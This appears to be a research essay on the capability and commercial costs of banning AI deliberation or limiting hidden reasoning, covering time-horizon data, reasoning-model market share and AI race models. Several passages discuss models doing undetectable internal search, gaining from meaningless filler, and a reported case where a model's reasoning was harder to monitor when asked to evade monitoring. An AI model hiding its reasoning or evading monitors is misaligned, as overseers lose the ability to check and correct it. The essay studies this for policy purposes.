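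The proof works by offering the agent choices. For example, a maintenance robot might be told to either repair a machine or fetch an engineer. If the robot is competent, the option it picks shows which is more likely to succeed. With enough well-chosen pairs of goals, an observer can recover the probabilities themselves. Richens and colleagues tried this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the error in the recovered model still shrank with goal depth at about the predicted rate.

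So a developer can't build a network that is good at long, varied tasks but contains no information about the consequences of its actions. The theorem does not show that the network plans, meaning that it searches its world model for a good course of action. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their proof does not show what the agent uses the model for. The network might have learned good responses directly, without searching. A developer could also leave the searching to a hand-written program that uses the network's predictions.

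But the theorem raises another concern about a ban, because a network that obeyed the ban and was still good at long tasks would already contain much of what a planner needs. The proof covers only environments that the agent can observe completely, so it is uncertain how far the theorem applies to office work or software projects.

### Tests with and without written reasoning

Sinha and colleagues measured how far models get on a long task when planning isn't required. They gave each model a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one or more words, looked up their values and added them to a running total. The words served as the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

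With one word per turn and no written reasoning, nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per step would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

One reason is that mistakes led to more mistakes. The researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, and accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Even three models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, got worse when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. It isn't clear how much of this was due to the training, since these models also don't see their earlier reasoning, and removing the history helped ordinary models too.

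A second test gave models all the words in one turn and measured the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six words, not even Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, managed more than 100. Among other reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. A developer who gives up reasoning has few remedies left, and one of them, taking a majority vote over many short answers, helped only a little.

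This looks like a penalty of at least 25-fold for a ban on deliberation, but the test may overstate it, because adding up a list takes no planning. A ban could let a model write down a running total while forbidding it to compare courses of action, and ordinary models got much further when simply prompted to show their working. On the other hand, the test supplies the plan, so it leaves out whatever a restricted model would lose by having to choose its own steps. A limit on hidden reasoning would not reduce performance here, because all of this reasoning is in text.

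Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has estimated the same kind of ability in human time. In December 2025 he had models answer maths problems immediately, with no chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a typical competition entrant 3.5 minutes. The length of problem that models could solve at this rate had been doubling about every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself guessed the human times, so the estimate is rough. If the trend continued, the length would reach about nine minutes by the end of 2026.

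### Converting the penalty into months

The evaluation organization METR tests models that are free to reason in text. Its main statistic is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced. A model's time horizon is how long humans typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also finds that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

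This growth rate gives a way to express a penalty as a delay:

months behind = 3.6 × log₂(unrestricted horizon / restricted horizon)

If a restriction cut the horizon from 27 hours to 1 hour, the developer would lose about 4.75 doublings (log₂ 27), which is 17 months of progress. This is close to the actual record. Twenty months before METR's latest report, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. The table applies the formula to other penalties.

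| Horizon under the restriction | Doublings lost | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5 hours | 1 | 3.6 |
| 2.7 hours | 3.3 | 12 |
| 1 hour | 4.75 | 17 |
| 9 minutes | 7.5 | 27 |

Nobody has measured which row applies to a ban on deliberation. The one-hour row implies a 27-fold loss, close to the minimum gap between the two DeepSeek models. The last row is extrapolated from Greenblatt's estimate for a model solving maths problems without writing out any working, so it probably overstates the loss from a ban that permits routine working.

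The delay would stay the same only if restricted models improved as fast as unrestricted ones. Suppose restricted models start with a horizon of 1 hour and unrestricted models with 27 hours, and both double every 3.6 months. After a year they reach about 10 hours and 272 hours, and the delay is still 17 months. If the restricted models double only every nine months, they reach 2.5 hours after a year, and the delay grows by 0.6 months every month, to 24 months.

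Some evidence supports the second case. Epoch AI, a research organization, found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. If training models to reason caused the acceleration, a developer who stopped might return to the slower rate. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may be confined to areas like maths and programming, where answers are easy to check.

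The conversion into months is sensitive to errors in the horizon estimates. METR (2026) warned in March that its suite had only about 230 tasks, which often left the estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that systematic errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is fairly good news for the conversion, which depends on the doubling time and the ratio between two horizons. An error that inflates both horizons by the same factor doesn't change their ratio.

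A more serious problem is that equal ratios may not represent equal amounts of progress. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A restriction that pushed a model from 30 minutes down to 3 would set it back fewer months than the formula gives, and the figure in the table's nine-minute row is probably too high for this reason as well.

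Software tasks with checkable answers may also be a poor guide to other work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's horizon had grown much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. This is limited reassurance for a restricted developer, because if horizons on real work double more slowly, the same ratio between two models' horizons takes more months to make up.

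The penalty could be smaller in work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who judged none of them useful. Giving up reasoning sacrifices less in work where unrestricted models are still of little use.

All of these delays apply to a ban on deliberation. A limit on hidden reasoning would still allow the written reasoning that today's long horizons depend on. If the limit were a cap at twice the current maximum depth, the immediate capability penalty would be close to zero. The penalty would become large only if rivals used recurrent depth or latent reasoning to build models that were much better or cheaper to run, and the theory gives some reason to think they could. The size of that penalty is unknown, and the 17-month figure does not measure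 it.

### Whether larger networks will shrink the penalty

The capability penalty may shrink as networks grow, because larger ones learn to do in one pass what smaller ones have to write out. In the running-total experiment, larger models stayed accurate for many more turns without any written reasoning, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. Greenblatt's doubling time of nine months is longer than METR's but still short. Recent models also seem to make better use of computation that leaves no readable trace. Many of them solve substantially more maths problems when meaningless filler comes before the answer, whereas models from before 2024 gained nothing from it.

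If this continues, the penalty on any particular task will fall. A five-minute maths problem that required a chain of thought in 2024 may not require one in 2027. A company that uses AI to sort invoices might then lose nothing by choosing a restricted model, even if unrestricted models were far ahead on month-long projects. The penalty on the longest tasks could grow at the same time, because the length of the tasks that unrestricted models can do is increasing faster than the length of those that models can do without a chain of thought.

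The skill a larger network absorbs may itself be learned planning, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's choice of rhymes was. If the network solves a five-minute problem in one pass by running a compressed search, its developer has reduced the capability penalty by allowing the learned optimization that the restriction was meant to prevent. An inspector enforcing a ban on deliberation probably couldn't detect this search, and a limit on hidden reasoning would permit it.

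How often a supposedly restricted model learns to search anyway probably depends on the work. On a narrow, repetitive task, a large network can store good responses to almost every input, so there is little reason to suspect search. Hubinger and colleagues argue that more varied work favours search, so a supposedly restricted model would be most likely to contain a planner if it kept up with unrestricted models on long, unfamiliar projects.

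## What the shift to reasoning models shows about demand

A capability penalty hurts a developer's sales only if customers would have paid for the missing capability. Customers have been able to choose between reasoning models and models that answer directly since September 2024, which provides some evidence on this. Most of the traffic that researchers can observe has moved to reasoning models, much as the writer Gwern Branwen predicted in 2016.

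### A forecast from 2016

Branwen was replying to a 2011 idea from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who distinguished tools from agents. A tool such as Google Maps works out which route scores best and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought developers could simply leave out that last step, and that a very capable tool would be much safer than an agent.

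Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) gives two reasons why tools would lose to agents. The first is economic. If a human's approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. The human may also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, players at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own errors, including misclicks. Branwen expected buyers to prefer agents unless the agents were considerably worse.

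The second reason is that a system becomes more intelligent when it can choose its own computations. A network gets more out of its computation if it can choose which parts of an input to look at again, how long to keep working and which data to learn from. Branwen also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can do whatever a tool can, because it can always decline to act, so it should never perform worse if it has learned when acting doesn't help.

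Tools in this sense are not the same as systems without learned optimization. Google Maps compares routes, and Branwen warned that an intelligent tool would contain planners of its own. The second argument is more relevant here because a reasoning model decides how long to work on a problem. Branwen conceded that regulation or fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents. The essay's reading list also includes a dissenting 2019 work by Eric Drexler, who argued that narrow tools would win economically.

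### From o1 to reasoning by default

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely adopted reasoning model, on September 12, 2024, and the full version that December. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its parameters.

Reasoning models handled a negligible share of the tokens on OpenRouter in early 2025 and more than half by that November, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to more than 300 models. The researchers, who work at OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, used records of billions of requests, which include the model, the time and the number of tokens, but not the text.

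The figure counts every token that reasoning models read or wrote, so it could be inflated because these models write more. This effect is probably small, since the average request in late 2025 had over 6,000 tokens of input and only about 400 of output, including any reasoning. The type of work makes more difference. Programming grew from about 11% of tokens to over 50% during 2025, and programming requests often exceed 20,000 tokens of input. A few developers running coding agents can use more tokens than a large number of people asking short questions, so half of the tokens could come from much less than half of the customers.

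Supply changed along with demand. GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 came out in 2025, and customers who wanted the best model got one that could reason, whether or not they cared about reasoning. Reasoning models' share has become less informative since then, because leading models now reason by default and customers adjust how much. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the model's highest test scores at any effort setting. Buyers compare these scores, so a developer that capped reasoning effort would look worse even to customers who rarely use the top setting.

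The use of agents has grown too. Vercel, a cloud company, runs a gateway that connects its customers' applications to models from many developers. The first edition of its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), based on seven months of traffic from more than 200,000 teams, found that agents accounted for 59% of tokens, after doubling in six months. This fits Branwen's economic argument, although the same customers often keep a human involved in important decisions.

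Customers also seemed willing to pay for quality. On OpenRouter, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used of the models whose prices Aubakirova and colleagues list, at about $2 per million tokens. Across all models, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use. If the lower price caused the extra use, halving a model's price would raise its use by less than 5%. But this compares different models, and the cheap ones were often weaker, so it doesn't show what customers do when a cheap model is nearly as good. Tully, Das and colleagues' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, a survey of about 150 technical leaders, likewise found that spending was concentrating on a few strong closed models. The survey named Anthropic the new market leader, but it came from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

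### Where customers do without reasoning

DeepSeek-V3 is a large exception in the same price data. It doesn't reason before answering, and it had about half the usage of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a fifth of the price. Demand for non-reasoning models lasted into 2026. On May 5, Vercel ranked Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning second on its gateway, with 9.1% of traffic. Its developer, xAI, also sells a reasoning version, so these customers deliberately chose the non-reasoning one.

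A more extreme case is Jev, from TypeSafe AI. Constantin (2026), in *TypeSafe Jev*, explains that it writes no text and only returns decisions with confidence scores. That makes it close to a tool in Karnofsky's sense, since other software or a person decides what to do with the answer. According to Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history*, the share of teams that used Jev on its first day was more than twice that of any other recent model, though many of them may only have been trying it out. It is also unclear whether Jev would satisfy a ban on deliberation, because a model that writes nothing could still search internally.

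Many customers send each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. Vercel found that high-volume workloads used more than 30 models on average. Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company, offers a router that picks a model by task and cost, and a report that flags requests a cheaper model could probably have served. The data company Databricks has a similar router for coding tasks. It also publishes advice with titles such as *The AI Bill is coming*, and reports that software bugs wasted $1 million a year of its own spending on agents. A few heavy users may account for much of the cost. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, cites a 281-fold gap in spending between the median business user and the 99th percentile.

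Routing gives a restricted model a way into the market, since a customer can use it for simple tasks such as sorting invoices and send harder work elsewhere. But Branwen's trivial proof applies here too. A developer of reasoning models can sell a version with the reasoning turned off, as xAI does, and compete for the same easy requests. A restricted developer would need some other advantage, such as a lower price or a specialized design. Some customers might also value the restriction itself, but these usage data show no sign of them.

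### How far behind a model can be

Open-weight models are the best evidence of how much lag customers tolerate, because the strongest of them trail the strongest closed models by a fairly steady interval. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average lag of about four months from Epoch AI's capability index, and gets 4.4 months from its own analysis of METR's time horizons. In that analysis, the horizons of closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can do tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model can (2^(4.4/5.5)). At METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would make those tasks 2.3 times as long.

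Customers have moved to these models quickly. The table combines figures for Vercel's gateway from Vercel's July 2026 index, its report on the following month, and *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | nearly 9% |
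| August | 56% | 14% |

The German technology site heise online (2026) reported that the token share had passed 70% by October. The late-2025 OpenRouter study had described a share of roughly 30% as an equilibrium, so conclusions about this market can go out of date quickly.

Other platforms show a similar trend. Blake reports that the open-weight share at Databricks rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, though Databricks counts only the models it hosts itself. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week to November 22. Most of the popular Chinese models are open-weight.

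All of these services attract customers who want to switch between models. Their data leave out people with a ChatGPT subscription and companies that buy directly from a developer, so the open-weight share of the whole market is probably lower. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) calls the available measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

The spending figures are less encouraging for a developer that has fallen behind. In August closed models took 86% of the money for 44% of the tokens, so customers paid nearly eight times as much per token for them. Part of this gap comes from customers choosing small open models, since the list prices of the best open models are much closer to those of their closed rivals. Still, closed models were about four months ahead and took most of the revenue. A developer that trains its own frontier models has to recover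 the cost, and selling a large share of tokens cheaply may not bring in enough to do so.

The lead matters more for some kinds of work than for others. Vercel found that DeepSeek's gains in July were concentrated in consumer products such as personal assistants. In professional knowledge work, Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3, an open model, by 92 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Not every customer would pay several times as much for that advantage. Among about 1,400 developers in Mozilla's survey, 17% named weak performance as a challenge with open models, and 27% named the cost of infrastructure.

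A model that lags by four or five months therefore seems able to hold a large share of usage if it is much cheaper. Users probably tolerate a longer lag for routine work. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, a cheap, fast model that is probably further behind than the best open one, handled nearly a fifth of all tokens on Vercel's gateway in July. Six months to a year is a reasonable guess for this work, but none of the usage data measure it directly. For the most valuable work, even a four-month lag is a significant disadvantage.

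A lagging developer also has to keep releasing models. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports Vercel's finding that models have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. With that half-life, a model would keep only an eighth of its traffic after 18 weeks. But these figures measure a model's age, and a new model can be months behind the best one.

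Some customers do stay. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro that June, were still active on OpenRouter in the fifth month. People who started later left much faster. Aubakirova and colleagues think the early users stayed because their model was the first to solve a problem they had, and they had built their systems around it. If so, a restricted developer would rarely win such loyal customers, because an unrestricted rival would usually have solved the problem first.

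A ban on deliberation that cut a model's time horizon to one hour would put it about 17 months behind the leading model, a far longer lag than that of open-weight models. Being behind matters mainly for tasks that the leading model can do and the lagging one can't. In Mozilla's comparison, these are tasks that take people about 8 to 12 hours, a fairly narrow range. Under the ban, they would be tasks that take people from one to 27 hours, which include much of the work customers now give to agents.

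The comparison may overstate how well a restricted developer would compete. Customers can run open-weight models on their own machines and customize them, which offsets some of the lag. The leading open models also reason, so their popularity shows that customers will accept an older or smaller reasoning model, but not that they would give up reasoning on long tasks.

### Paying for results

Customers seem to want finished work, however the model produces it. Many chose a model that doesn't reason when it was good enough, as Grok and DeepSeek-V3 were for some purposes. A developer under a ban could keep these customers, and could win back others if hand-written search or a set of narrow services gave equally good results. The shift to reasoning models doesn't rule this out, because few customers could buy the same results without reasoning. But it suggests that customers won't accept much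 worse results on valuable work to avoid reasoning.

A limit on hidden reasoning faces much less resistance from customers, because it allows the written reasoning they have been paying for since o1. The price of that reasoning may cause trouble. Developers generally bill written reasoning as output, and OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning cost 50 cents. At the same rate, a model that reached the same answer after 2,000 tokens would cost 10 cents and usually finish sooner. OpenAI also charges extra for speed, with a mode that runs up to twice as fast at twice the standard rate.

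Customers who care only about results therefore have a reason to prefer models that write less. Shorter reasoning may just mean less waste, but it can also mean that the model does more of its reasoning internally. OpenAI reported in an announcement that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring, and attributed this partly to Astra's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. In the same announcement, OpenAI quotes a customer who praises Astra for using up to 20% fewer tokens than other models.

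## Models of racing and the penalty a developer can bear

A developer that falls behind loses customers, and whether it then gives up its restriction depends largely on its rivals. Suppose one of three similar AI companies stops training its models to plan. Its next model is worse than it would have been, so some customers leave. The rivals spend those customers' money on chips and staff, which widens the gap. Even if both rivals think planning systems are dangerous, each can foresee that if it gave them up alone, it would lose sales and everyone would still be exposed to its competitors' systems.

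Economists and AI safety researchers have modeled this kind of race mathematically. None of the models discussed here includes a ban on deliberation or a limit on hidden reasoning. But in these models, safety trades off against speed or performance, so a capability penalty stated in months fits fairly easily.

### The leader's margin

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The race works as follows:

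- Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

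When every team knows every capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It is better off holding back as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses

s = Δ / e

or 1, if the lead is larger than e.

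The lead can be expressed in months, although the model itself doesn't use them. Suppose full compliance with a restriction delays a developer by M months and the leader is L months ahead. The lead is then L/M on the model's scale, and the leader's level of compliance is L/(e × M).

If the leader is 4 months ahead, enmity is 0.5 and a ban on deliberation slows a fully compliant team by 17 months, the leader complies to a level of 4/(0.5 × 17), or 47%. The second team could win by cutting its own compliance to 23.5%, but it would then succeed only 23.5% of the time, which is worth no more to it than letting the leader win (0.47 × 0.5). The leader gives up 8 months of progress, twice its lead, and the chance of disaster is 53%. The leader could comply fully only if it were at least 8.5 months ahead.

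In general, the leader can give up L/e months, where L is its lead in months and e is the enmity between the teams. This is more than its lead because the second team is afraid of causing a disaster itself. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team with no precautions is certain to cause one, which few developers believe about their own systems. If the probability were D instead, the same reasoning would let the leader comply fully with a restriction that delays it by up to L or L × D/e months, whichever is larger. With the 4-month lead and an enmity of 0.5, that is 6 months when D is 75%. When D is 25%, it is only 4 months, because a leader whose rivals aren't much afraid of disaster can give up no more than its lead.

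This supports the common objection that a leader with a large margin can do more for safety. Developers behind the leader have no such margin, though, and the leader's own may be small. The planning scenario in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that the leading company is 1 to 12 months ahead.

Adding competitors raises the risk of disaster. With μ and e both equal to 1, the probability is 67% for two teams and 83% for five, because the top two of five are likely to be closer in capability. The risk is also higher when teams know each other's capabilities. Two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, face a 50% risk. AI developers publish test scores and sell their models, so full information seems the most realistic case.

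A lead may last longer than its length in months suggests. Followers make some of their progress by copying the leader, and they have less to copy as the gap closes. Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a leader that halts completely while a follower, who had been keeping pace, carries on:

time until the follower catches up / lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

Here u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research. If copying supplies 80% of the follower's progress, u is 4, and a six-month lead lasts about 12 months. But the 80% was derived from an assumed 12 months, so it shows how much copying would have to supply for the lead to last that long. Gan is also writing about two countries. With several developers, the followers can copy each other, and the leader would probably get less extra time.

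Whether a restricted developer gets any of this extra time depends on how the restriction treats existing models. If the developer can keep selling them while it works to match them under the new rule, it has in effect paused. If it has to withdraw them, it bears the full penalty at once.

### Racing labs and a common rule

A second paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), estimates how much faster labs would go if they competed than if they followed a common rule. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A larger share gets the lab to the end of the period sooner, but leaves less time for safety research to reduce the danger.

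Two forces push the labs to go faster than they would if they chose their speed jointly. One is competition for commercial leadership. A lab that speeds up raises its own chance of winning and lowers its rivals' chances, but if all the labs sped up equally, nobody's chances would change. The other is the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of all of them, but each lab considers only its own loss when deciding how fast to go.

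The effect appears in the hurdle that one more month of delay has to clear, meaning how much it must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. Danger here is cumulative hazard, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). Under a common rule the hurdle is just the monthly discount rate r, because waiting costs the industry only time. For a racing lab it is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

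where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The common-rule hurdle is then 0.25% a month and the racing hurdle is about 8.3%, 33 times as high.

This result comes from a contest that is not winner-take-all, in which a lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level.

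| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

In all four cases the labs spend 5% of their computing power on safety. If they spent 25%, the common rule would bring the risk down to 4.1%. Racing labs would put everything else into capability research, and their risk would still be 53.6%. When safety research becomes more productive, racing labs also speed up, and so lose about a quarter to a third of the benefit. A restriction that made models safer might have the same side effect if developers took it as a reason to hurry in other ways.

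The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs are assumptions, not predictions. They come from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for domestic regulation. Gan also assumes the prize share and the division of computing power, then sets κ at the value that makes racing labs choose 50% research. The figures for the common rule depend on the 75% and the 18 months. When Gan starts from a 25% risk under racing, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and the racing hurdle is only 6.9 times the common one. The finding that the racing hurdle is higher is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how much higher it is.

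Gan also calculates what happens if one lab slows down and the other two respond as they like. The last column of the table comes from applying Gan's formulas for arrival dates and the prize to these results.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab is restrained | Risk if all three are | Restrained lab's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
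| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

If only one lab adopts the common-rule pace, it achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would achieve. Its rivals slow down somewhat, but the lab gives up nearly all of its chance at the prize for a benefit that everyone shares. Gan concludes that the AI safety accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 will not slow the race, because it lets each lab choose its own speed.

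These results are about research speed, and only some of them apply to a restriction on design. The commercial results apply well, because a lab that arrives late loses customers whether it slowed down on purpose or used a weaker kind of model. In Gan's contest, a lab 4 months behind two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 27% of the time, and one 17 months behind wins 12% of the time.

The safety benefit in Gan's model does not apply directly to restrictions on learned optimization. Delay helps in Gan's model because safety knowledge accumulates month by month, whereas a restriction is supposed to make an AI model safer at any given level of capability, even if it causes no delay. A restriction could therefore be better than slowing down, or worse if the restricted models learn to search anyway, and Gan's calculations do not show which.

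### Who pays for accidents

Most race models include the damage an accident would do to the developer responsible. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster leaves the winner with nothing, and in Gan's, a catastrophe wipes out every lab's stake. The labs race anyway because each bears only part of the loss but gets the full benefit of its own speed.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes incentives that these models mostly leave out. Customers may prefer a company with a reputation for safety, courts can make companies pay for the harm they cause, and regulators can punish them. Even with these incentives, the paper predicts that competition will push companies to invest too little in safety. For learned optimization, the reputational incentive is probably weak at present, because customers can't tell whether a model searches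 internally, though they can tell when it gives bad advice. An accident that people could trace to a planning system might change this quickly.

### Computing costs and unequal rivals

The cost of a restriction may also depend on how much computing power developers can buy. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are

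A × (safety computing)^α × (performance)^(−θ)

and its performance grows as the computing power it devotes to performance, raised to a power β. The number θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. If developers double both kinds of spending, the odds of safety change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both equal to 0.5, the odds fall by 29% when θ is 2 and rise by 19% when θ is 0.5.

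For evenly matched developers, cheaper computing power makes the race more dangerous exactly when θ exceeds α/β. Restrictions on learned optimization may well be in this range. The penalty for obeying a ban on deliberation is larger on longer tasks, so it grows as the best models improve.

Jensen and colleagues also qualify the argument that a leader has room to be safe. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make the risk as small as one likes, because rivals can no longer compete and the winner can turn its attention to safety. A small subsidy can increase the risk, because the developer spends it on trying to win. Favouring the more safety-conscious developer usually helps if it is much more cautious than its rivals, but often backfires if it is only slightly more so. A government that wanted one company to build restricted systems would have to give it a lead larger than the penalty,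 since a modest grant might only make the race closer.

### Restraint without an enforcer

Developers might restrain themselves if each expected the others to retaliate against any that did not. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, where a firm's top speed is 1. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

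Whether they can hold back together depends mainly on the size of that risk. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and g is 0.5. The firms' behaviour then depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as unattractive as it really is:

- Below 0.5, two firms that start level with safety research can't sustain a permanent slowdown, because each does better by racing whatever the other does.
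- Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 1, keeping pace is stable and all-out racing is not.

In the middle range, both firms would prefer to hold back, but neither can make the other do so by slowing down alone. Two developers might therefore accept a large capability penalty without any law requiring it, as long as both believed the danger was serious and each could see what the other was doing.

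The second condition is a problem for restrictions on learned optimization. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm whose progress stays hidden until it releases a model. With a six-month delay and g at 0.5, a firm that secretly went at full speed would gain a three-month lead before its rival could respond, and would keep it. At intermediate levels of risk, and if the hazard never rises too high, mutual restraint survives only when the delay is short enough. Very high risk can sustain restraint at any delay, but low risk cannot sustain it however short the delay.

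Violations of a ban on deliberation would take a long time to detect, because inspection can't reliably reveal them. Rivals might first suspect a violation when a supposedly restricted model did surprisingly well on long tasks. Developers could hold each other to a limit on hidden reasoning much more easily, because inspectors can check it before training begins.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose a safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to lower it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can respond, which gives each firm a reason not to cut safety.

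### How people play the game

All of these models assume that developers calculate their best move. Evolutionary models, which The Anh Han and colleagues have applied to AI races since 2020, assume that developers imitate whoever is doing well. A developer compares its results with another's, and the further behind it is, the more likely it is to copy the other's strategy. Unsafe development then spreads if it brings better results, even if nobody has worked out why it does. Han and colleagues used this approach in 2021 to study government incentives. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but only taxes can go too far and suppress useful innovation.

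In Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, human volunteers played such a race. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. In each round, two players acting as companies chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, 2.4 units against 1 when the other player chose Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 units.

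Unsafe choices increased a player's risk of losing everything, but the risk applied only if the player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player who chose Unsafe half the time faced half the maximum.

The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a separate test of people's attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The clearest pattern the researchers found afterwards was that players copied their opponents. If both players had been choosing Safe, one Unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe next.

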